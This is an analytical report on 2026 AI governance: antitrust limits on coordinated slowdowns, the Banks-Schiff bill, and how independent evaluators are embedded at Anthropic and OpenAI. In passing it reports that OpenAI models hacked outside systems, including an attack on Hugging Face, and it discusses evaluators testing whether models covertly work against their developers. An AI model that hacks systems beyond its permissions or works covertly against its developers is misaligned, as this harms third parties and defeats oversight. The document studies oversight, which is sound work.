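The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff must first show an agreement, so a company that slows down alone is fairly safe. But it achieves little, because its rivals carry on.

If there is an agreement, a court will usually judge it under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits to competition against its harm. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement automatically, or "per se", without considering any justification. These include price-fixing and agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause looks a lot like an agreement to limit output, since competitors would be promising not to develop or release products.

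A safety purpose might not make a coordinated slowdown legal, even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had decided that competition was good for the country and an industry could not exempt itself. Felstead thinks a court might be more generous about AI, because the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies. But a company's lawyers would have to advise it before any court had ruled, knowing that plaintiffs can claim three times their losses and that state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government approves.

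The more likely a pause is to work, the greater its legal risk. Felstead examines a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a danger test, its developer stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until somebody fixes the problem. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the antitrust risk is low. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses, the scheme is more defensible than a formal agreement among the companies, but one company's failed test can still hold back another's product. A formal agreement carries the most risk. It also needs commitments, notices, verification and penalties for cheating, all of which would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

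On 21 September, little more than a week after the essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reported a complaint alleging that the four companies, including Musk's SpaceXAI, had already coordinated a slowdown, potentially harming paying subscribers. The allegation is unproven. Public essays and friendly replies are weak evidence of an agreement, though talks about pausing would be much more useful to the plaintiffs.

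Most safety cooperation is easier to defend than a coordinated slowdown because it doesn't require any company to sell less. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists several kinds, including sharing information about incidents and alignment methods, testing one another's models, pooling compute for safety tests, and setting standards. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only ones already on the market, possibly because working on unreleased models would have attracted regulators' attention. Felstead worries that legal uncertainty deters companies from cooperation that a court would probably allow.

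Existing law offers some help. A 2015 cybersecurity law exempts companies that exchange information about cyber threats. A law on joint research guarantees that courts will judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason and limits damages to actual losses, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues that these and other routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

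The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Few wanted Congress to write an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The agencies had withdrawn their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, when Lina Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), leaving companies with less guidance.

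### What the Banks-Schiff bill would allow

Senators Jim Banks, the Republican sponsor of the GAIN AI Act, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 23 July, before Amodei published his essay. The announcement from Banks's office, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), presents the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage and describes a narrow safe harbour for sharing threat information and coordinating "defensive measures". It doesn't mention slowing development. The bill's text goes considerably further than the announcement.

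| Kind of cooperation | Risk under existing law | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about threats | Low, with an exemption for cyber threats | Exempt if the companies act in good faith and only for AI security |
| Testing models jointly | Usually the rule of reason | Exempt on the same terms, including lending staff, data or hardware |
| Agreeing to delay or limit AI | Possibly illegal per se | Exempt if the only purpose is to reduce listed risks and the companies first notify the Justice Department |

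The listed risks include theft by China and other adversaries, help with biological or cyber weapons, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in ways that make those dangers more likely. The last two are very close to Amodei's reasons for pacing. Companies could agree to limit a model's training as well as its release.

The bill limits the exemption. A company that claims it must prove that it acted in good faith and that other purposes played no more than an insubstantial part. If it can't prove both, private plaintiffs can still sue. A pact to protect profits under cover of safety would therefore be illegal, provided somebody could show the companies' intent.

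Other protections are weaker than the sponsors claim. Their press release says that the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing, market allocation, monopolization and boycotts. In the bill's text, that prohibition applies only to sharing information and assistance, not to agreements to slow down. Price-fixing would still fall outside the exemption, because a price agreement is not a way of delaying AI. Boycotts are more troubling, because the bill covers agreements to limit the "release, deployment, use" of AI without specifying that it must be the companies' own AI. Read literally, the text could let several cloud providers agree not to host a competitor's open-weight model if they could prove that their sole purpose was security. A judge might well doubt them, but the drafters could remove the problem by extending the ban on boycotts to slowdown agreements and limiting the exemption to each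 company's own models.

The Justice Department would also have little power over a slowdown. Companies would have to tell it about the risk and the proposed restriction before starting, but they would not have to wait for approval or set an end date. The department would have to keep the notice from the public, so a start-up might never learn why several larger companies had changed their behaviour at once. The attorney general could seek an injunction if the companies failed to prove their purpose or if the slowdown would probably increase the overall security risk, but not solely because it harmed competition.

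Felstead had proposed something stricter than the senators, who treated pauses nearly the same as information sharing. He suggested a broad exemption for sharing information, modelled on the cybersecurity law, but an amendment to the joint-research law to allow pauses through a "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable process".

Google was the only frontier developer among the supporters whom Banks's office quoted. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode, which had both sponsored SB 1047, also backed the bill, as did the Heritage Foundation. Most of these supporters praised information sharing, so their support is weak evidence that they wanted companies to agree to limit the pace of AI development. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

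### The cartel argument

Erick Erickson, a conservative radio host, compared the companies' plan to a cartel and cited the airlines as a precedent. The precedent is a good one. In the early 1970s the airlines' federal regulator, Stigler's example of a barrier to entry, allowed American, United and TWA to agree to cut flights on several long routes, which left passengers with fewer flights to choose from.

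A cartel can profit without keeping anybody out. Suppose three companies each spend $10 billion a year on new models, and each matches the others so closely that none gains customers. If they agree to go half as fast at half the cost, each saves $5 billion. The loss comes from outsiders, who now have a better chance of catching up and taking business away. Let S be a company's yearly saving and R the yearly profit it loses to outsiders. The agreement pays when

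S > R.

At an R of $3 billion, each company in the example is $2 billion better off, and at $6 billion it is $1 billion worse off. The figures are invented, but the example shows why saying that a slowdown helps challengers doesn't fully answer the charge. Customers could still be worse off because products would improve more slowly. They might gladly accept that if the danger is anywhere near what Amodei described, but in the *Professional Engineers* case the Supreme Court left that kind of decision to Congress, not to sellers.

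Other critics were more concerned about the companies' market position. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir who now invests in start-ups, warned of an oligopoly. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration described the request for an exemption as "moat-digging", and that AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller developer, also criticized the proposal. His opposition deserves some weight because a slowdown at the frontier is supposed to help companies like Cohere, though he may have had other reasons for opposing it.

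Khan and the journalist Timothy Noah criticised the plan from the left. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse", but proposed a way to structure safety talks until Washington had better leadership. Karpf asked whether the industry should police itself at all, especially under the guidance of the man whose company was winning the race. His objection is closer to a charge of weak-rule capture than to a complaint about barriers, because a private agreement could replace a law.

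Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, Khan's successor at the FTC, doubted the companies' sincerity because they were asking for safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He did not oppose all cooperation between competitors, since he had voted in December 2024 against withdrawing the agencies' guidelines on it. His suspicion also has some legal basis. Felstead points out that obeying an order from Congress to stop at a dangerous threshold would not be a conspiracy, so the companies would hardly need an exemption. But President Trump had dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "HOAX", so a company that believed its own warnings might reasonably ask for a law and, in case none passed, for permission to act without one.

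By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the industry's action is clearer here than in the dispute over SB 53, because companies were asking officials for permission to coordinate. It is much less clear whether they intended to protect themselves, and no policy had shifted in their favour.

### What the companies stood to gain before their listings

Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public while their chief executives warned that AI was dangerous. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, asked experts, analysts and former government evaluators what the companies had to gain. They thought the companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. The warnings let the companies present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed new capital.

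Anthropic answered that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI noted that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Amodei's warnings long predate the listing, which supports Anthropic's reply, but the request for a joint slowdown was much newer, and so was Anthropic's lead. Karpf notes that the company was boasting of a $30 trillion market and had posted two consecutive profitable quarters.

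Investors might not like a slowdown, because they buy shares in AI companies largely for growth, and a promise to improve more slowly threatens it. But an agreement that cut every leading company's spending would make profits easier to forecast, and a company that warns its product is dangerously powerful is also claiming that it is powerful. A wish to please investors could therefore have led a company to support or oppose a slowdown, so the timing alone is weak evidence of motive. A letter to investors that described pacing as a way to protect margins would be much stronger evidence.

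Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a separate charge of agenda capture. She told the Associated Press that the companies were again discussing existential risk while neglecting present dangers, such as military AI systems that already kill people. Ethics scholars made the same complaint in 2023, and it would apply even if the companies never slowed down.

### When a follower reaches the limit

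Defenders of pacing have two main replies to the cartel argument. One is that a speed limit binds only the leaders and lets everyone else catch up, as Amodei had said in August about stricter testing. The other is that a narrow exemption under government supervision is not a cartel. Both replies hold up reasonably well while the leaders are ahead, but they need to be tested against the case where a follower catches up.

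Suppose a follower is G months behind and keeps its old pace, while the leaders slow to a fraction k of theirs. It catches up after

G / (1 − k)

months. Kimi K3 was probably about six months behind the best closed models in July. If the leaders went half as fast and Moonshot did not slow down, it would draw level in a year. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. That would delay the meeting but wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

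If the follower then joins the agreement, it has caught up with the leaders but can't overtake them. The leaders keep their larger customer base, their chips and their contacts in government, while the follower gives up trying to build a better model, the one thing that might have let it beat them. A company might see this as a poor reward for years of catching up. Its customers would still benefit from having another supplier at the frontier, so the result is better for competition than if nobody had caught up.

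If the follower stays out, it can pass the leaders. They would then have to speed up again, which ends the slowdown, or find a way to stop the follower. In the earlier inequality, the follower's success raises R, and the leaders can lower R by getting the limit applied to the follower. They therefore have a financial reason to turn their safety agreement into a rule for everybody. They could ask Congress for a binding limit or for measures against foreign models. Under a literal reading of the Banks-Schiff bill, they might even try a boycott.

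The safety argument for slowing the leading developers also applies to those behind them. If a model above some level of ability is too dangerous for Anthropic to build, it is too dangerous for Cohere or Moonshot. Once a challenger can build such a model, pacing must either restrict the challenger or allow the model to be built. Amodei accepts this for authoritarian countries in his third step, a global agreement.

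Whether government supervision answers the charge that the agreement is a cartel depends on what the supervisor can do. A regulator that set the limit itself, published its reasons, gave followers a hearing and let the limit expire unless renewed would make collusion much harder. It would also centralize control, with the familiar risk that large companies would influence the regulator. The Banks-Schiff bill provides for notice and a possible injunction, so the companies would choose the limit and a government lawyer would check on them afterwards, which is a weak basis for denying that the agreement is a cartel.

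### Whose models a limit would hold back

A coordinated slowdown needs a way to measure AI progress. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers being better. If a model typically gives the right next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is about 8, roughly as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from this kind of prediction, and published OpenAI's measurements even though they would give competitors a clearer idea of its position.

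Eight days later OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed people's. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The proposal also praised competition for giving people choice and helping prevent a concentration of power.

Under Pachocki's version, each company would adopt the common limits individually, which is legally safer than a joint promise. Some risk remains, because companies that publish identical limits and expect one another to respect them have come close to an agreement. If they kept to the limits only because their rivals did, a plaintiff could cite that as evidence of an agreement.

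Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data, released Anthropic's equivalent figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but thought perplexity had serious drawbacks as a limit. It measures a model after the first stage of training, when the model has only learned to predict text. It leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems and learns from the results. Kaplan argued that perplexity therefore misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a perplexity limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

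These objections deserve some suspicion because they come from an executive criticizing a rival's measure, but there is outside evidence for them. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight models that started out equally good at predicting text. Later models still improved about 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier as a whole, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, liked perplexity as one measure among several.

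| Yardstick | Whom it would stop first | How a company could still improve its models |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers with the largest training runs | More efficient training |
| Perplexity | Developers with the best text prediction | More reinforcement learning, or training on another model's answers |
| Tests of what a model can do | Developers with the most capable models, however they trained them | Abilities that the tests miss |

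Compute has become a poor way to identify the leading developers. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier. A limit set at that figure, the threshold in both Biden's order and SB 53, would not have applied to those models but would have held back a less efficient competitor that needed more compute to reach the same ability.

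A perplexity cap would hold back the companies whose models predict text best, leaving them to compete through reinforcement learning. A follower whose models were worse at prediction could improve through both prediction and reinforcement learning. It could also train on a leader's answers, as American companies accuse Chinese developers of doing, and gain ability without its perplexity coming near the cap. Among the signatories, a perplexity cap would therefore favor followers more than a cap based on ability tests would. It would also do less to slow the self-improvement that worried Amodei, since companies could keep training models to do AI research.

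Capability tests come closer to measuring the danger, and they would apply to a trailing company as soon as it became as capable as the leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic would each probably prefer the measure that least restricts its own methods, so neither should choose it alone. The choice also matters to companies such as Cohere, which would be subject to the limit if they caught up.

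## Embedded evaluators and Anthropic's draft federal bill

Companies that agree to slow down need some way to check that the others are doing so. Amodei therefore made outside evaluators the first step of his September plan, ahead of any agreement on pace, and committed Anthropic to that step without waiting for other companies. Embedded evaluators have continuing, employee-like access to an AI company. They can observe and report but can't stop anything, and hardly anyone has called the measure a barrier to entry. Critics have argued instead that the evaluators are too close to the companies (evaluator capture) and that voluntary checks will take the place of law (weak-rule capture).

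### What METR can see at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, had been reviewing Anthropic's work under much tighter restrictions. For its September assessment of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mostly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it, but did neither.

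Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team now had employee-like access. Six METR staff have company equipment and desks and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave up its veto, though it can still require narrow redactions. Anthropic reasons that some safety evidence would help criminals or competitors if it were public, so outsiders should examine that evidence and publish their conclusions.

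Anthropic does not pay METR in cash, and it wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Its other evaluators, which have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish, include the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture is an odd choice because in December 2025 it had announced a large partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to its clients. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed. One of its conditions is that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company.

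### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce, a nonprofit, likewise says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

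| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and research, with employee-like access | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | The same, plus limits on using what employees say |
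| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | The same, plus a ban on results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will spend six weeks on site from early December. They can read the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI covers the computing costs but pays no fee. Disagreements can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

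The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most damaging of these terms, because the public will learn least about the kind of use that has caused the most alarm. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish what it finds. OpenAI's worst disclosed incident, the attack on Hugging Face, began inside its private research environment.

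Six Apollo Research staff will work at OpenAI for four months. Apollo can't publish something an OpenAI employee has told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it some other way. A company might reasonably want protection from gossip, but the rule also lets OpenAI hold back an engineer's candid account of what went wrong. In return, Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the deal.

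Goodfire is hardly an outside check. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic has kept the stake, OpenAI's closest rival owns part of the company assessing OpenAI. The Forum's guidelines would require Goodfire to disclose that stake but would not forbid it. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the rules of two American heart associations, under which an expert with ties to a competing drug's maker can join a discussion but cannot vote.

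### Bank supervisors or Enron's auditors

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf replied that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines, while Anthropic is choosing its own evaluators. He thought the arrangement looked more like the energy company Enron's use of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved its books before it collapsed in 2001.

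He was particularly worried about pay. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argued that an evaluator who has the same skills, sits at the next desk and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. If the evaluators earn salaries like Anthropic's, the money will probably come from funders who are also deeply invested in the company.

The Enron comparison is good, though it undermines part of Karpf's argument. The law already required Enron to have its accounts audited, and that requirement alone did not make its auditor honest. Enron chose and paid Andersen, which in 2000 earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. METR has no such fees to lose. A law that required every AI company to choose and pay its own evaluator would resemble the Enron arrangement more than the voluntary scheme does.

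In the newsletter essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, which Karpf quotes, Gyges (2026) lists METR's ties to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. It refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be very expensive. Some of its money has come indirectly from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders hold shares in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

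Friendships between evaluators and the people they evaluate are a real problem, and an accounting firm would have to keep anyone with such friendships off an audit. The funding link, which runs through a RAND programme that gave METR $10 million, is weaker. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR but admits there is no proof. METR also has other donors, and it reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, or about $2 million for each of the roughly 35 employees it has told the press about. With that much money, METR can probably pay its staff far more than a fifth of an Anthropic salary, although much of it will go on computing.

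The objections about staff numbers and legal authority are harder to answer. Six people cannot follow everything that a company with thousands of employees does, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Gyges finds it strange to call this capture, because METR was never a regulator. METR has agreed in the past, saying it did not mean to claim that it audits companies or provides meaningful oversight. On this view, anyone who presents METR's work as a substitute for supervision is more at fault than METR.

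The revolving door that Karpf predicted appeared about seven weeks later. According to Bak-Coleman, who cites METR's disclosures, one evaluator on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. METR still correctly answered "No" to the relevant question on the Forum's checklist, because the question covers only people who work for both organisations at the same time. It would also exclude someone who had left the company a month earlier. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks its authors about competing interests over the previous four years.

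The same few people also hold roles across the evaluation groups. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of a METR board member who was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. OpenAI's four assessors may therefore offer less variety of judgement than four unconnected groups would.

### What METR published in November

METR's reports of 5 November are the best available test of these criticisms. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

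METR had also read the private version of that August report. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The 0.03 difference, though trivial as a measurement, was important because Anthropic's public reassurance depended on the number being below two.

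METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but suggested that those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models, so METR's influence on the decision is unclear.

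An evaluator anxious to please could easily have let "less than two" stand. METR (2026) had already written in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and badly framed questions. Anthropic responded over the following months by giving METR more access. This counts against the claim that METR can't risk criticising its host.

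But none of it did Anthropic much harm. METR agreed that the risk was low, so the company didn't have to stop anything. A finding that a company's models are improving twice as fast as before embarrasses its safety team but pleases its investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to investors at the time. A finding that Anthropic should delay a profitable model would test METR's independence much more severely.

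The redactions are a more serious weakness. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore know METR's conclusion and that experts could dispute it, but they lack the evidence to judge it themselves.

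Anthropic's explanation may be sincere, since helping rivals to build AI faster would defeat the purpose of pacing. But the same redactions would also protect its commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers talk of "auditing" and "verifying" premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Accountants apply rules that other accountants can check, while AI evaluators still mostly offer judgements. She worries that if the evidence stays secret, researchers can't develop the standards that would make those judgements dependable.

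### The accord and the bill that senators blocked

The companies made similar promises to the president. On 29 September Donald Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named for the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of checks that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

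- controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same assessment;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord created no new legal requirements and no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and left open the possibility of Congress one day turning the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the accord only "a start", and David Sacks crediting Trump's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility".

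The four layers would be a respectable design if someone could enforce them. Without enforcement, they all depend on a company heeding warnings. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, an evaluator who found the same problem could report it to the board, but the board could also ignore the report.

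That same day, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have required safety reviews. The timing looks like weak-rule capture, with a voluntary promise taking the place of a law. But Trump had been resisting new AI safety rules for months, and the accord may only have given him something to announce. To establish capture, a critic would need evidence that the signatories worked against the bill, or that senators cited the accord as a reason to block it. A record like that of OpenAI's dealings with the European Commission before the AI Act would help.

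### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's five principles

On 16 October *Politico* described a draft federal bill from Anthropic. The bill reportedly set its limits at $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured, the same figures California's SB 53 uses to define catastrophic risk. The technology writer Brian Merchant argued in his essay "We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future" that the bill was too weak.

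Limits that high leave out most of the harm AI is known to have done. A hiring system that wrongly rejects 100,000 applicants injures nobody physically, and a chatbot that contributes to a dozen suicides falls well short of 50 deaths. Such gaps are acceptable in a law about catastrophes if other laws deal with the rest, but not if the federal law also cancels state rules on hiring or chatbots. Companies would then have exchanged everyday duties for ones that may never apply. Anthropic said in June that Congress should override state laws only with something at least as strong. A critic could fairly hold any bill the company drafts to that condition on each subject it covers.

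The following month, Amodei asked for considerably more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors), and pacing of the frontier. The accord already covered versions of risk assessment, auditing and outside evaluation, but only as promises. Speed limits and pacing go beyond the accord, and they are centralizing because somebody would have to decide how fast a company may proceed.

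Merchant's complaint about weakness is harder to make against these principles than against the October draft. In September, Karpf had made a different complaint, that Amodei supports only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, by asking the government to require everyone to adopt practices Anthropic already has. The November essay partly fits that description. Amodei presents the company's voluntary steps as a demonstration of the principles, so Anthropic would spend less to comply with a law based on them than a rival starting from nothing would. He answers that going first is how Anthropic gets the rest of the industry to raise its standards, and admits that this works better for a company in the lead.

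The effect on small companies depends on exemptions. The financial limits in Anthropic's June plan would exempt nearly every start-up from hosting embedded evaluators. Without those limits, a company of 50 people would need the same secure workspace and legal review of reports as a company of 5,000.

A newcomer that grew past the limits could run into a shortage of evaluators. METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic and OpenAI have already engaged it and several of the other groups that can do this work. If the law required an embedded team before a company could release a model, the newcomer might have to wait for a team to become free. A public body with its own evaluators, or a rule letting a company proceed if no qualified team is available, would keep the safety check from becoming a barrier to entry.

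### Making evaluators harder to capture

An evaluator who finds something damning can report it fully or soften it. Let V be the value to the evaluator of future access or a job at the company, and p the amount by which a harsh report lowers the chance of getting it. Let R be the damage to the evaluator's reputation if outsiders discover that the report was soft, and q the probability that they do. Leaving conscience aside, softening the report pays when

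p × V > q × R.

Karpf's evaluator earns $80,000 and could earn $400,000 at Anthropic, an extra $1.6 million over five years. If a harsh report would cut the chance of getting that job by 25 percentage points, honesty has an expected cost of $400,000. If exposure would do $1 million of damage but has only a 10% chance of happening, softening the report has an expected cost of $100,000, so the evaluator has a financial reason to do it. At a 50% chance of exposure, that cost would rise to $500,000 and the reason would disappear. The figures for the lost job chance, the damage and the chance of exposure are invented, but they show why heavy redactions affect the evaluator's incentives as well as frustrating readers. Redactions make a soft report harder to detect, which lowers q, the chance of exposure.

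A legal right of access would lower p, because the company could no longer remove an evaluator for writing a harsh report. Anthropic's June plan would offer part of this protection, since an agency could act against a company that denied its evaluator enough time or access. The voluntary arrangements give evaluators no such protection.

Limits on evaluators taking company jobs would lower V. After Enron, Congress barred an accounting firm from auditing a company for a year if someone from its audit team had taken one of the company's top financial posts. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors also include cooling-off periods. A rule for AI evaluators should cover job talks during an assessment too, which the Forum's checklist does not. But few people have the necessary skills, and some of them will not become evaluators if the work keeps them out of better-paid jobs for long.

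Public funding would address Gyges's complaint about donors who own shares in Anthropic, and a levy on the largest developers could supply the money without letting any of them choose who receives it. But it would make evaluators dependent on the government. The Trump administration was already in dispute with Anthropic when its June directive led the company to withdraw Fable 5. Public money doesn't guarantee openness either. Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) often did not disclose its test results, according to reporting that Yew and Judge cited in 2025. A fixed budget for several years, and a right to publish that officials can't override, would reduce these risks.

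Companies will always have some secrets that evaluators should not publish. An agency could still receive every report in full, along with the power to question the evaluators and overrule redactions that protect a company's reputation rather than its security. That would raise q even when the public sees little. Under the current terms, Transluce's full report will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.
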